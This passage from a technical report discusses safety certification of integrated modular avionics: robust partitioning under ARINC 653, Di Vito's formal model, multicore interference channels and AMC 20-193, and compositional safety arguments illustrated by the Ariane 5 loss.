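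A restart clears a temporary problem, such as a flipped bit in the fuel application's data. It helps much less with a design error, because the restarted software may fail again as soon as it receives the same input. Health monitoring also misses faults that trigger none of its checks. Computers often have a watchdog, a timer that resets the machine unless the software restarts the count regularly. Rushby reports that a design error on the Magellan spacecraft left a program in a loop that did nothing except restart the count, so the watchdog never reset the machine. The spacecraft recovered only because other components could force a reset.

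### Why compliance with ARINC 653 is not enough

ARINC 653 specifies what each call must do, but operating system vendors decide how to implement it. In Krodel's examples, one vendor might use a single scheduler for partitions and the processes inside them, while another uses two. A vendor might run device software in the kernel, close to the hardware, or in a partition, where it is easier to program but the platform must copy data more often. Some vendors had considered adapting existing operating systems to the specification by reverse engineering. Krodel concludes that each implementation needs its own verification, since application developers will otherwise rely on behaviour that nobody has confirmed.

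An operating system can pass a set of compliance tests and still fail to keep applications apart. It could start processes correctly, deliver messages in order and report errors with the right codes, yet let a disk write anywhere in memory. The tests would not reveal this unless an application happened to give the disk a bad address. The configuration tables can also defeat the partitioning. If they assign overlapping memory to two partitions, a fully compliant operating system may set up the overlap as specified.

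### Di Vito's model

A more direct test of partitioning is to compare what an application does on the shared computer with what it would do alone. Di Vito (1998), in *A Formal Model of Partitioning for Integrated Modular Avionics*, a report for NASA, turned this comparison into an equation. Let *C* be the list of instructions that the shared computer carries out, in order, with each instruction labelled by the application it belongs to. *D*(*C*) is the list of results those instructions produce. *P*(*L*, *a*) is what remains of any list *L* after removing everything that doesn't belong to application *a*. The platform keeps its applications apart if, for every application *a*,

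*P*(*D*(*C*), *a*) = *D*(*P*(*C*, *a*)).

The left side of the equation lists application *a*'s results when the shared computer runs all the applications. The right side lists the results when an identical computer runs only *a*'s instructions. If the other applications have made no difference, the two lists are the same.

In Di Vito's example, each of two applications reads a sensor, adds 1 to the reading and sends the sum to an actuator. The first application reads 7 and the second reads 12. The platform is flawed because both applications store their sums in the same memory location, number 1001. The table shows the contents of location 1001 after each step for two possible orders of execution.

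| Step | First order | Location 1001 | Second order | Location 1001 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Application 1 reads 7 | empty | Application 1 reads 7 | empty |
| 2 | Application 1 stores 7 + 1 | 8 | Application 1 stores 7 + 1 | 8 |
| 3 | Application 1 sends **8** | 8 | Application 2 reads 12 | 8 |
| 4 | Application 2 reads 12 | 8 | Application 2 stores 12 + 1 | 13 |
| 5 | Application 2 stores 12 + 1 | 13 | Application 2 sends 13 | 13 |
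| 6 | Application 2 sends 13 | 13 | Application 1 sends **13** | 13 |

In the first order, application 1's results are 7, 8 and 8, and application 2's are 12, 13 and 13. Each would produce the same results on a computer of its own, so this run satisfies the equation. In the second order, the computer switches to application 2 before application 1 has sent its sum. Application 1's results are now 7, 8 and 13, so the equation fails, and an actuator has received a value from application 2.

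The flaw was present in both runs, but a laboratory that tested only the first order would have seen two correct applications. Di Vito therefore proved that the equation holds for every possible order if each instruction reads and writes only what the platform has allocated to its own application, and if the platform allocates nothing to two applications at once. The shared location 1001 breaks the second condition. He checked the proof with PVS, a program that verifies each logical step.

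That proof covers a simple platform on which the applications share no registers and send no messages. In a second version, the applications take turns using the same registers, and the kernel saves and restores the contents at each switch. The proof for this version needed about 30 supporting results, compared with about 10 for the simple platform.

Di Vito had to change the comparison to account for messages between applications. If flight management runs alone, it receives no fuel figure, so its results will differ from those on the shared computer even if the partitioning is perfect. His third version gives each application its own memory but keeps one common store of messages, so flight management still receives the fuel figure. With this change, he could again prove that the results match. The proof also shows that when two applications exchange messages, they do not affect the memory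 of a third.

The model does not represent time. If the fuel application produces the right result 50 milliseconds late, the two lists are still identical and the equation holds, so temporal partitioning needs separate evidence. The proof also concerns a mathematical description of a platform, so someone still has to show that a real kernel and processor match that description, including details such as instructions that an interrupt can stop partway through.

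### Evidence that partitioning works

Most of the argument for a real platform is analysis. Engineers list every resource that partitions share, work out how one partition could affect another through it, and identify what prevents this. The list has to include resources that no application uses deliberately, such as the cache. Rushby warns that shared paths are easy to overlook. Two functions on different processors may look independent even though their messages use the same data line. Krodel recommends that vendors identify and classify an operating system's weaknesses much as a safety assessment treats hazards. Application developers must handle any weaknesses that the operating system can't correct, so the vendor has to tell them about these.

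One mistake in the software that turns the integrator's tables into settings for the MMU can undo the protection of every partition. Krodel wants a second, independently written program to compare the final settings with the original tables and look for overlaps, where two partitions are assigned the same memory location.

Tests are the next source of evidence. Some test applications exist only to try to break out of their partitions. They try to write to every address outside their own memory, execute instructions reserved for the kernel, call services with nonsensical values, loop forever and flood their ports. An application in another partition records whether its data change or its windows open late. A company that tried out a robustness test plan from Krodel's research found that much of it could be done in ordinary functional testing, provided the requirements covered such misuse.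 The rest could raise design questions that nobody had considered.

These tests can only confirm that particular attempts fail. Engineers can safely estimate how an aircraft wing will respond to a load between two tested loads, but they can't do the same for software. A kernel might handle 9,999 combinations of interrupts and time windows correctly and fail on the next. Rushby therefore argues for supplementing tests of the real platform with proofs like Di Vito's, which cover every case but only for a model of the platform.

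Like Krodel and Romanski, Di Vito requires the kernel to meet at least the level of the most critical application on the platform. Every line of a level A kernel is expensive, so developers have a strong incentive to keep it small. Rushby prefers a kernel that does little besides partitioning, with each partition containing whatever other operating system services it needs. A fault in those services then stays in the partition.

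Rushby argues that a platform needs partitioning even if all its applications are level A. Each of them has passed the strictest process, but it is much harder to show that software never does anything unintended than to show that it does its job. An application that briefly overflows its buffer may continue to work perfectly while it damages a neighbouring application. Its own tests would not reveal the problem, and its developers may never have considered the neighbour, since they did their analysis before anyone decided which applications would share the computer.

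### False messages through permitted ports

Partitioning does not check whether a message is true. Suppose an error in the fuel application makes it report 9,000 kilograms when the tanks hold 6,000. The application stays within its memory and time window and sends the figure through the correct port, in the right format and on time, so the health monitor detects no fault. Flight management then calculates a longer range than the aircraft can fly. Di Vito's equation still holds, because the fuel application would have sent the same wrong figure from a computer of its own.

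Separate computers would not have prevented this either, so neither EASA nor Rushby counts it as a failure of partitioning. Rushby notes that the designers of a federated aircraft can make its functions detect and tolerate a faulty source of data. Flight management could, for example, subtract the fuel the engines have burned from the amount loaded before take-off and warn the crew if the result is far from the reported figure. The developers of flight management have to plan that check themselves, because the platform only has information about which applications may send the fuel figure and how often.

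## Multicore processors and interference through shared hardware

A multicore processor has several cores, the parts that execute instructions, on one chip. On a single core, the kernel's time windows ensure that the fuel application and flight management never run at the same moment. On two cores they can run simultaneously, each in its own window. The MMU still stops either from writing to the other's memory, but their requests for data go through the same interconnect, the circuits that join the cores to the rest of the chip, and the same memory controller, which handles all traffic with the main memory. If two requests arrive together, one has to wait. The cores may also share a cache.

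The kernel controls only which partition runs on each core. When cores compete for shared hardware, the hardware determines which request goes first, perhaps thousands of times within one scheduling window, and the chip's maker may not publish the rules for this.

Avionics suppliers want multicore chips because they can fit more functions into one box and because many single-core processors are likely to become obsolete, according to *Multi-core Processors* (2016) by the Certification Authorities Software Team (CAST), a former international group of regulators. Most multicore chips are meant for servers and mobile devices, where a short wait does little harm. In *Assurance of Multicore Processors in Airborne Systems* (2017), a Thales report for the FAA, Mutuel, Jean and colleagues note that a chip maker regards interference as a performance bottleneck, while an avionics manufacturer has to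 treat it as a malfunction. For some aircraft systems, a single missed deadline can count as a catastrophic failure.

### Interference channels

The FAA's *Use of Multi-Core Processors* (2024) defines an interference channel as "a platform property that may cause interference between software applications or tasks". A shared memory controller is a simple example. Suppose the fuel application spends 3.2 milliseconds calculating and needs 40,000 reads from main memory. Each read takes 100 nanoseconds, and the core waits for each to finish before requesting the next. With the other core idle, the reads take 4 milliseconds, so the application finishes in the 7.2 milliseconds that its supplier measured.

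Now the maintenance application starts on the second core and reads from memory continuously. The controller serves the two cores in turn. In the worst case, every request from the fuel application arrives just as the controller begins a request from the maintenance application, and waits 100 nanoseconds for it to finish. Each read then takes 200 nanoseconds. With four cores, a request might wait for three others.

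| Cores using the memory | Time per reading | All readings | Calculation | Worst-case execution time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 ns | 4.0 ms | 3.2 ms | 7.2 ms |
| 2 | 200 ns | 8.0 ms | 3.2 ms | 11.2 ms |
| 4 | 400 ns | 16.0 ms | 3.2 ms | 19.2 ms |

The fuel application has a window of 10 milliseconds, so one busy neighbouring core is enough to make it miss its deadline. The partitioning on its own core still worked correctly. The window opened and closed on time, and no other software touched the application's memory.

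Other channels are harder to spot. If two cores share a cache, the other core can displace the fuel application's data in the middle of its window, so emptying the cache at every switch no longer gives the application a predictable start. A core's private cache may also be affected. *Interferences within a certifiable design methodology for high-performance multi-core platforms* (Khelassi, Suchert and colleagues, 2026) models a chip on which everything in a core's private cache must also be in the shared one. If another core pushes data out of the shared cache, that data may disappear from the private cache too.

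Two cores can interfere even when they use different resources. *Mitigation of interference in Multicore Processors* (2024), a white paper from the operating system vendor Wind River, gives an example with a ring interconnect, where one core's traffic to one resource forces a second core's requests for a different resource to take another route. An engineer who listed only the resources that both cores use would miss this interference.

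Interference can affect more than timing. The FAA warns that the interconnect may reorder requests from different applications or make their data inconsistent.

### Measured slowdowns

Mutuel and colleagues tested the P5040, a four-core Freescale processor that several avionics suppliers favoured at the time. One core ran the software under test while the others ran a program that kept the same memory controller busy. A short routine that only loaded data from memory, with one of the caches disabled, took about three times as long as when run alone. A cockpit program that combines data from several sources took nearly four times as long.

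They also cite an earlier experiment by Nowotsch and colleagues, who found a slowdown by a factor of 20 on the P4080, an eight-core processor from the same series. If each request took the same time as before and the eight cores took turns, no program could run more than eight times slower, so the worked example above must omit something. One possible omission is the order in which the memory controller serves requests. According to Jean, Mutuel and Soulat (2020), in *Assurance of Multicore Processors*, a controller may favour a burst of requests from one core because it can serve them more efficiently together. The other cores then wait for much longer than one turn.

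Rapita Systems' *Multicore Timing analysis for Critical Systems* describes a demonstration in which competition for shared resources slowed an object-recognition program almost tenfold. Rapita sells tools for testing interference, and the program isn't flight software, so the figure is mainly evidence that large slowdowns aren't limited to one series of chips.

More recent work has also tried to predict which parts of a program are vulnerable. Khelassi and colleagues used a Raspberry Pi 4, a cheap four-core computer that is not avionics hardware. They timed test programs 100 times alone and 100 times alongside programs that overloaded the shared cache or the memory, then trained a machine-learning model to predict the slowdown from a program's instructions. The model's accuracy rose from 42 to 72 percent when they also trained it to attend to the parts of each program that used the shared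 cache heavily. It never underestimated the slowdown for one matrix calculation that they tested at different sizes. The model might help developers find code worth rewriting, but 72 percent accuracy is far too low for evidence that level A software will meet its deadlines.

### The regulators' answer

DO-178C was written for processors that execute one program at a time, and it doesn't require evidence that software running on several cores at once will still finish in time. CAST's paper set out objectives to fill this gap, but as a position paper it was neither policy nor official guidance. EASA later adopted most of it with little change in *AMC 20-193 Use of multi-core processors* (2022), and the FAA did the same in its circular of January 2024.

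Both documents apply when at least two cores are active and the processor, or any software on it, is level A, B or C. Apart from plans and a final summary of compliance, the main objectives are these:

| Subject | What the applicant has to show | Levels A and B | Level C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Configuration | The chosen settings let the hardware and software meet their requirements | Yes | Yes |
| Interference channels | The applicant has identified those that could affect the software, and the protection against them works | Yes | Optional in some cases |
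| Resource use | Worst-case demand from all the software stays within the processor's capacity | Yes | No |
| Software verification | Every application works and finishes in time with everything running | Yes | Yes |
| Exchanges between components | Tests have exercised the flows of data and control, including those between cores | Yes | Yes |
| Failures inside the processor | The equipment detects them and contains their effects | Yes | No |

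CAST had a separate objective for settings that change by accident, for instance when radiation flips a bit that controls a core's speed. The agencies now cover such changes in their guidance on electronic hardware.

The applicant must reduce or limit the effect of any channel that can affect the software in the final configuration. Jean and colleagues mention Memguard, a tool that uses the processor's counters to limit how often each core uses the memory. In the worked example, suppose such a limit allows the maintenance application only 10,000 memory reads during the fuel application's window. At most 10,000 of the fuel application's requests then have to wait, which adds 1 millisecond instead of 4. The worst case falls from 11.2 to 8.2 milliseconds, and the application fits in its window again.

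The guidance assumes that applications stay on the cores assigned to them at start-up, so an operating system that moves them between cores during flight needs a separate justification. The guidance doesn't cover simultaneous multithreading, in which one physical core runs several programs at once, because the FAA considers that the industry and the authorities don't yet have enough experience with it. It also exempts cores in lock-step, which run identical software so that the equipment can compare their outputs.

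### With and without robust partitioning

How an applicant may test the software depends on whether the platform provides robust partitioning, which the agencies divide into two parts for multicore processors. Robust resource partitioning means that a partition can't contaminate another's code, data or input/output, use more than its share of any resource, or be harmed by a failure in hardware that belongs only to another partition. Robust time partitioning means that no partition uses more than its allotted time on its core, whether the other cores are idle or all busy.

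Rushby wanted software in one partition to have no effect at all on the performance of software in another. The second definition is weaker. It allows the fuel application to take 7.2 milliseconds with idle neighbours and 11.2 with a busy one, provided that its allotted time covers the longer figure. Rapita Systems interprets CAST's version of the definition as a guarantee that each partition meets its critical deadlines despite interference.

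On a platform that meets both definitions, suppliers may test their applications and measure their worst-case execution times without the software on the other cores running. On any other platform, they may do so only for software that the applicant has shown to be protected from interference. All other software must be tested and measured on the actual processor in its final configuration, with the rest of the software running. The FAA considers simulations a poor substitute because interference arises from internal mechanisms that the chip's maker does not disclose.

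Applicants may skip the interference analysis if nothing on the processor is above level C and the safety assessment doesn't call for robust partitioning. If they skip it, the same rule applies and they may not test separately.

Incremental acceptance is still possible on a multicore processor, but only if the platform supplier does much more in Task 1. To count as robustly partitioned, a platform must also meet the other multicore objectives, including the one on interference channels. The supplier therefore has to find these channels and limit their effects before it knows which applications will interfere with each other through them.

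### Testing against the worst neighbour

Matthews and VanderLeest propose verifying the partitioning within DO-297's six tasks by using interference generators, programs that deliberately overload one shared resource, such as the main memory. In a 2020 presentation, Rapita Systems described the aim as measuring each application's timing independently of the others, including applications added later.

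For the fuel application, the platform supplier might begin in Task 1 by running a generator on the second core that tries to exceed its allowance of 10,000 readings, and confirming that the platform stops it. In Task 2, the fuel supplier would run its application on the first core beside the same generator. If the longest run takes 8.1 milliseconds, it is within the calculated limit of 8.2, and the supplier can report the result without having seen the maintenance software. The integrator then has to check that the final configuration gives every core the allowance used in the tests.

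The generator represents every neighbour the application might have, so the result holds only if no real neighbour could delay the application more. The heaviest load may not cause the longest delay, because memory controllers adapt to the pattern of requests, and short bursts at the wrong moments could cause longer waits than steady heavy traffic. A supplier would need generators that produce many patterns, and a reason to believe that the worst one is among them.

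The method can also reduce the performance a supplier can count on. Jean and colleagues discuss the simplest version, which stresses every shared path as hard as possible and applies the largest slowdown to all applications. Its great advantage is that the result doesn't depend on what the applications do. But without severe restrictions on how software uses a commercial chip, the slowdowns are so large that the equipment may not perform well enough. In the worked example without any limit on memory use, four copies of the fuel application would need 28.8 milliseconds one after another on a single core. The supplier would have to allow 19.2 milliseconds for them on four cores, so they would do the work only 1.5 times as fast.

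They suggest testing with more realistic neighbours instead. A profile would describe how heavily a type of application uses each resource, how bursty its requests are and whether it reads adjacent addresses in sequence. The platform supplier would then leave out test programs that don't behave like any plausible application. This gives smaller slowdowns but sacrifices some independence, because the results cover only applications that fit the profiles. It also requires companies to agree on the profiles early, when they may know little about the software or want to keep it confidential.

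### Has anyone found every channel?

An interference generator can only stress a channel that somebody has identified. If the supplier overlooks one, an application may pass its tests alongside every generator and still run late alongside another real application.

Even the channels that engineers know about are too numerous to test one by one. Mutuel and colleagues count the possible interference paths, meaning the combinations of components that could be using shared resources at the same time. Let *c* be the number of cores and other devices that can send requests on their own, *d* the number of engines that copy data directly between memories and devices, and *t* the number of memories and devices that receive requests. Each core is either idle or using one of the *t* targets, which gives it 1 + *t* possibilities. Each copying engine is either idle or moving data from one target to another,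 possibly the same one, so it has 1 + *t*². After subtracting the case in which everything is idle, the number of paths is

(1 + *t*)^*c* × (1 + *t*²)^*d* − 1.

A chip with two cores, one copying engine and four targets has 5² × 17 − 1 = 424 paths. A larger one, with eight cores, one external device that sends its own requests, two copying engines and seven targets, has 8⁹ × 50² − 1, or about 335 billion. Testing each of these once, at one test per second, would take more than 10,000 years. One test per path isn't enough, because the delay also depends on the type and length of the requests and the area of memory they reach.

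These figures are upper bounds. The usage domain can forbid some combinations, for instance by requiring unused devices to be switched off. If the cores are identical, a test on one pair can represent the others. A test with six busy cores may also cover cases with fewer, unless the chip behaves differently when more cores are active, such as by lowering its clock speed.

The remaining tests are still only a sample. Jean and colleagues write that analysis of a commercial chip "cannot aim at being fully exhaustive", and that not even the manufacturer could test every configuration. They want the applicant and the authority to agree in advance on when testing may stop. One of their approaches assumes that similar tests produce similar delays, so a well-spread set of tests leaves only small gaps. But a chip may have an isolated combination of requests that causes a delay very different from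 those of similar combinations. The analysis can limit the size of the gaps where such a combination might lie, but it can't rule one out.

Engineers can also search for interference channels with a model of the hardware. PHYLOG, the method Khelassi and colleagues use, starts from a description of the chip and works out which combinations of requests should interfere. Engineers then run small test programs to check these predictions, and revise the description if programs that should be independent slow each other down. This process can reveal a channel that nobody expected, as it did with the private caches. But the description comes largely from the manufacturer's documents, which were so sparse for several devices on the Raspberry Pi's chip, including its graphics processor, that the researchers had to represent each device as a single block.

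The agencies don't prescribe a method for finding the channels, but the FAA expects an applicant who discovers one late in a project to handle it the same way as the others. It also suggests a safety net independent of the processor, such as a separate monitor that switches to a backup when the fuel figure arrives late, even if nobody knows which channel caused the delay. Mutuel and colleagues caution that a missed deadline is weak evidence of interference, since other faults can cause one. They recommend combining several external safeguards because no single one seems to fit the problem well.

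## Inferring a safe whole from separately accepted parts

Tasks 1 to 4 give an applicant evidence about a platform, about each application and about one configuration of them all. The applicant needs a conclusion about the system they form together. Set out step by step, the reasoning has four premises:

1. Each part meets its requirements within stated conditions.
2. The integrated system keeps to those conditions.
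3. The parts interact only through declared interfaces.
4. Engineers have analysed the interactions through those interfaces and found them acceptable.

If all four are true, the integrated system should meet its requirements. The evidence for each comes from different tasks:

| Premise | Source of the evidence | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Parts meet their requirements | Task 1 for the platform, Task 2 for each application | The fuel application finishes within its 10-millisecond window |
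| 2. The system keeps to the conditions | Task 3 for totals and configuration, Task 4 for the aircraft | All the windows together fit into 80 milliseconds, and the equipment bay stays below 55 °C |
| 3. No undeclared interactions | Task 1 for partitioning, Task 3 for the tables that list the permitted connections | The cabin lighting software can't delay or overwrite the fuel application |
| 4. Declared interactions are acceptable | Task 3 between applications, Task 4 with the rest of the aircraft | Flight management copes when the fuel figure stops arriving |

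The inference also assumes that meeting all the parts' requirements is enough to meet the system's. If no application is required to warn the crew about a fuel leak, every part could meet its requirements and the crew would still get no warning.

### Composability

ED-124 calls a system composable if integrating a new application does not invalidate any verified requirement of the applications already on it. EASA lets an applicant take credit for composability at two points. The application's developers can rely on work already done on the platform, and the integrator can rely on the new application not disturbing the others.

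Suppose a platform hosts 20 applications without isolating them from one another. Any of the 20 × 19 / 2 = 190 pairs might interfere. Testing every pair isn't enough, because three applications can exhaust a shared memory that any two of them would fit into. Each application can be running or stopped, so there are 2²⁰ − 1 = 1,048,575 combinations with at least one running, and a twenty-first application would roughly double that number. With composability, the work is one platform acceptance, 20 application acceptances and a check of the configuration. A twenty-first application adds one acceptance and another configuration check.

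In practice the saving is smaller. *Just-in-Time Certification* (Rushby, 2007) puts the configuration data of IMA systems at up to 50,000 lines, and a mistake there can damage many functions at once. EASA also makes an exception for applications with functional coupling. The fuel application and flight management exchange data, so the integrator has to analyse them together. If the 20 applications have 30 such connections, the integrator has 30 more items to analyse, still far fewer than a million.

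In the slides of Rushby's *Beyond Integration*, composability means that a component keeps its properties inside a larger system, while compositionality means that the system's properties can be derived from those of its components. Composability ensures that the fuel application and flight management each still do what they did in Task 2. It does not ensure that the crew will learn about a fuel shortage in time, which depends on both applications, the cockpit display and the crew.

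Rushby (2011) argues in *Composing Safe Systems* that partitioning is enough by itself only for properties that amount to an absence of information flow, such as a rule that nothing passes from a secret partition to a public one. Most notions of safety emerge from the interactions of many components, so the first three premises can't establish the conclusion without the fourth.

### Assumptions and guarantees

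Rushby looked for a way to analyse those interactions when the committees behind DO-297 were just starting work. In *Modular Certification*, Rushby (2001) gives the example of Concorde's tyres. In normal operation, the tyres affect the aircraft through the load on the wheels and the heat they give off after retraction. An engineer could check a tyre's strength and its ability to handle the take-off run without knowing much else about Concorde. But a disintegrating tyre can penetrate the fuel tanks in the wing. The same tyre might not pose this hazard on another aircraft, and the only way to find out is to examine it on that aircraft. Rushby concluded that separate certification in its most general form is infeasible.

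He then asked a narrower question. If engineers have examined the software for two functions of the same aircraft, each under assumptions about the other, can they conclude that both will work together on a shared computer?

Computer scientists use assume-guarantee reasoning to infer the properties of a whole system from those of its parts. For example, the developers of application A show that it delivers a property *p* as long as its surroundings deliver *q*, and the developers of application B show that it delivers *q* as long as its surroundings deliver *p*. When A and B run together, each is the other's surroundings, so the pair should deliver both *p* and *q*.

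Accepting each part on the assumption that the other behaves correctly looks circular, and without care it is unsound. Suppose two applications each repeat the cabin temperature that the other reports. Each reports a figure below 40 °C as long as the other does. This remains true if both report 60 °C forever, but the conclusion that both figures stay below 40 °C is then false.

In *Modular Certification*, a seminar presentation with the same title as the earlier report, Rushby (2002) removes the circularity by adding time. If each application's figure depends only on the other's figure one step earlier, and both start below 40 °C, neither can be the first to exceed 40 °C. Kenneth McMillan had published a rule of this kind, and Rushby checked it for two components with PVS, the program Di Vito used for his partitioning proofs.

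### Adding failures

Assume-guarantee reasoning is a verification method, used to show that software works. Certification must also show that the system stays safe when something has already gone wrong, so the assumptions about a neighbouring application must cover what it does after it fails.

Rushby's example is a jet engine's controller and the controller of its thrust reverser, which redirects the engine's thrust to slow the aircraft after landing. The reverser's software may normally use sensor readings from the engine controller. Its developers have to make it check that these readings are intact and recent, and respond safely if they stop arriving. The developers may still need to assume that the engine stays under control, but the people who certify the engine have to establish that anyway.

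Each application then offers a series of guarantees, from normal behaviour at level 0 to the worst tolerable behaviour. For the fuel application, these might be:

- Level 0: a figure accurate to within 1 percent.
- Level 1: a figure accurate to within 5 percent, from the remaining sensors.
- Level 2: no figure, and a clear signal that there is none.

Flight management might respond to a level 1 fuel figure by adding a margin to its estimate of the aircraft's range. If that poorer estimate then made the fuel application perform worse, each could degrade the other until both were useless. Rushby calls this danger the domino effect. To prevent it, developers show for every level *i* that an application delivers level *i* or better whenever its internal faults are no worse than level *i* and everything it interacts with delivers level *i* or better.

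The levels also reduce the number of cases. Twenty applications with three levels each have 3²⁰, or about 3.5 billion, combinations of levels. Rushby's rule requires only 60 arguments, one per application per level, although each argument has to cover every mixture of neighbours at that level or better.

All of this assumes partitioning, under which a faulty application can harm the others only by sending them bad data or performing its function badly.

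In practice, suppliers may not know about each other. Rushby points out in *Composing Safe Systems* that two such suppliers need luck or unusual foresight to make assumptions and guarantees that fit together. He suggests calculating, early in the design, the weakest assumptions under which a component still works.

He demonstrates this with a pair of identical processors that perform the same calculation and shut down if their results differ. An automated tool searched for ways the pair could still deliver a wrong result. It found the obvious one, in which both processors fail and produce the same wrong answer, and another in which both work correctly but receive different wrong inputs that happen to give the same result. The designers can eliminate the second case by comparing the inputs as well as the results. Whoever uses the pair still has to consider the assumption that the two processors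 never receive the same wrong input.

### Safety cases in modules

The same dependencies can also be recorded in a safety case, a structured argument from evidence to the claim that a system is acceptably safe. Kelly (2001), in *Concepts and Principles of Compositional Safety Case Construction*, divides this argument into modules that correspond to the parts of the system. Each module has a published interface listing the claims it supports, the evidence it uses, the context it assumes, and the claims that need support from other modules.

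To combine two modules, engineers match the claims that one needs with the claims that the other supports. They then check that the evidence and context of the two are consistent, and record the result in a contract. A contract for the fuel figure might contain these entries:

| Entry | Content |
|---|---|
| Modules | Flight management, fuel measurement, platform messages |
| Claim that flight management needs | It receives an accurate fuel figure or a warning that there is none |
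| Claims that meet the need | The fuel application sends an accurate figure or a warning; the platform delivers messages uncorrupted and flags old ones |
| Agreed context | Fuel in kilograms; cabinet air between −15 °C and +55 °C; figure updated every 100 milliseconds |

Matching the modules' claims is easier than checking that their arguments are consistent. Kelly describes two modules whose arguments hold for 10–20 °C and 20–30 °C respectively. Each argument may be sound, but the ranges share only one temperature, so the arguments are of no use together. Other conflicts are harder to spot. For instance, a failure analysis in one module might treat two components as independent, while a diagram in another shows that they depend on each other.

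Kelly applies the scheme to an IMA system with two applications and divides the safety argument into 14 modules. Ideally, ten of them stay the same whatever applications the platform hosts. One of these contains the argument that applications can't interfere through shared memory or the scheduler, and another contains the argument that the platform doesn't corrupt messages. The other four modules cover the two applications, the interactions between them, and the specific configuration. The argument that the fuel application sends the right figure is therefore in a different module from the argument that the figure arrives intact.

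Assume-guarantee reasoning and Kelly's contracts both record what one part needs from another. Assume-guarantee reasoning can produce a proof that a computer checks, but only for properties stated precisely enough. Kelly's contracts allow any kind of evidence, including expert review, and engineers must notice when two pieces of it conflict.

Kelly also argues that a modular argument can address the behaviour of the whole, but that combinations of effects need modules of their own. A template argument by C. H. Pygott, which Kelly reprints, gives an example. On some IMA systems, applications may report one another as failed, and the platform then restarts the reported applications elsewhere. An application that starts quickly might report a slower one because the slower one hasn't begun sending messages yet. This could use up much of the platform's spare capacity before any real fault occurred.

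### Where the premises can fail

**Parts that don't meet their requirements.** Acceptance is good evidence for the first premise, that each part meets its requirements, but it isn't proof. In *Just-in-Time Certification*, Rushby reports that static analysis, which examines code without running it, found significant numbers of anomalies in avionics software at levels A and B. Their frequency did not discernibly differ between the two levels. He suggests that some suppliers may develop software for both levels in the same way and just test the level A software more. An anomaly isn't necessarily dangerous, but these results make it harder to treat an accepted part as faultless.

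The interference channels of multicore processors are the hardest case of unintended interfaces so far. If an applicant can't show that it has found all of these channels, the evidence for the third premise covers only a sample of them.

**Interaction through the aircraft.** Partitioning has no effect on some interactions. Even if the engine controller and the thrust reverser's controller run on separate computers with no connection between them, they interact through the engine. If the reverser's doors come unlatched while the engine is producing more than idle thrust, the thrust could blow them off.

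To prevent this, the reverser's controller must send the engine controller a request for idle thrust. An engineer who studied only the data that the computers exchange would find no reason for this request, because the need for it comes from the physics of the doors. Rushby therefore wants engineers to examine each controller together with a model of the equipment it controls. Such models combine software states with equations for continuous quantities such as thrust, and in 2007 he thought the methods for reasoning about them still needed work.

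The third premise, read literally, is therefore false of every aircraft. It becomes reasonable only if the declared interfaces include physical ones, which software suppliers usually can't list by themselves.

The fourth premise has to cover false messages as well as missing ones, including a computer's false messages about its own health. Rushby's slides describe an Airbus A340 flying from Hong Kong to London in February 2005 that diverted to Amsterdam after two engines had lost power and the crew had discovered that they were critically low on fuel. The aircraft had two fuel control computers, which compared their condition so that the healthier one could send data to the rest of the aircraft. Both had faults, and the one rated healthier could not send anything. The backup systems never took over, because the computers indicated that they had not both failed. These computers were not on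 an IMA platform, and better isolation between them would not have corrected the false indication.

**Common design errors.** Each premise concerns a single part, but an error shared by several parts can defeat the backups. Rushby derives the usual target for catastrophic failures, one per billion flight hours, from a fleet of 100 aircraft. If each aircraft flies 3,000 hours a year for 33 years, the fleet flies about 10 million hours. If ten systems each have ten failure conditions that could be catastrophic, each condition can have a probability of only about one in a billion per hour.

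Two computers that each fail once in 100,000 hours, for unrelated reasons, would both fail in the same hour about once in 10 billion hours, well within the target of one failure per billion hours. But if a design error makes both fail on the same input, and that input occurs once in a million hours, the pair misses the target by a factor of 1,000.

The first Ariane 5 rocket, lost in 1996, had an error of this kind. Rushby's *Modular Certification Research Activities*, a presentation that predates DO-297, traces the loss to unrecorded assumptions. The inertial reference systems, which measured the rocket's motion, had worked well on Ariane 4, but Ariane 5's greater horizontal velocity caused an arithmetic overflow. The flight control system switched to the backup, which had already failed for the same reason. The flight control system then interpreted diagnostic output as flight data and swung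 the nozzles as far as they would go, which destroyed the rocket.

Two premises were false here. The rocket flew outside the conditions in which the reference system had proved reliable, because nobody had properly recorded the system's velocity limit. The analysis of interactions assumed that only random hardware faults could cause a failure, which made a double failure seem too improbable to plan for.

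### Certifying the whole system anyway

Given these gaps, authorities have understandably been cautious. Rushby writes in *Compositional Certification* that although DO-297 allows incremental work, "the initial certification is always whole system". Authorities also reserve the right to look inside components. He attributes this to the problem of interactions, which regulators handle by examining the whole system and the inside of every component. In *Just-in-Time Certification*, he wrote that the new IMA guidelines fell far short of endorsing the certification of a system without re-examining the content of its certified components.

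One reply is that the aircraft-level safety assessment settles these questions, so partitioning never had to. That assessment starts from functions, regardless of which computers run them. Engineers ask what happens if each function is lost or goes wrong, alone or with others, and turn the answers into requirements. For the thrust reverser, they would require that the controllers never allow reverse thrust in flight or door movement while the engine is above flight idle. Rushby agrees that there is "no avoiding the need for holistic analysis" of such physical coupling.

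On this view, one can infer from the accepted parts only that sharing a computer adds no hazard that separate computers would have avoided. The rest of the case for safety comes from the safety assessment. This fits EASA's guidance, which leaves the safety assessment process to other documents. EASA also says that the general process for developing aircraft systems may cover some of ED-124's objectives but doesn't cover all of them.

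This reply is a largely convincing account of what incremental acceptance is for, but it relies on the people who assess the aircraft knowing a good deal about its components. In 2007 Rushby doubted that even the integrator of a modern airliner could see into all of them, because manufacturers contract out so much work and buy so many components off the shelf. Engineers also do most hazard analysis by hand, using fairly general descriptions of the system. If those descriptions leave out a supplier's assumption, as with Ariane's velocity limit, the assessment is likely to miss it. Rushby concluded in *Beyond Integration* that deriving a system's assurance entirely from its components "may not be fully achievable", but that engineers could go much further towards it.

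Later guidance has changed this only in part. Under EASA's 2018 document, formal credit comes only from a European technical standard order authorisation, the counterpart of the FAA's TSO approval. An authorised platform brings credit for Task 1, and an authorised set of applications on such a platform can bring credit for Tasks 2 and 3. The FAA's draft circular, *AC 20-170A*, also has a table of the credit available from technical standard orders.

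EASA has no way to transfer credit from one aircraft's certificate to another's, so an applicant who reuses a component must present the earlier evidence again and show that it applies to the new aircraft. The agency still certifies the aircraft, but it may agree with the applicant on a lighter demonstration for the reused component, such as one that omits the Task 2 reviews of software development and verification.

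## Changing and reusing accepted parts

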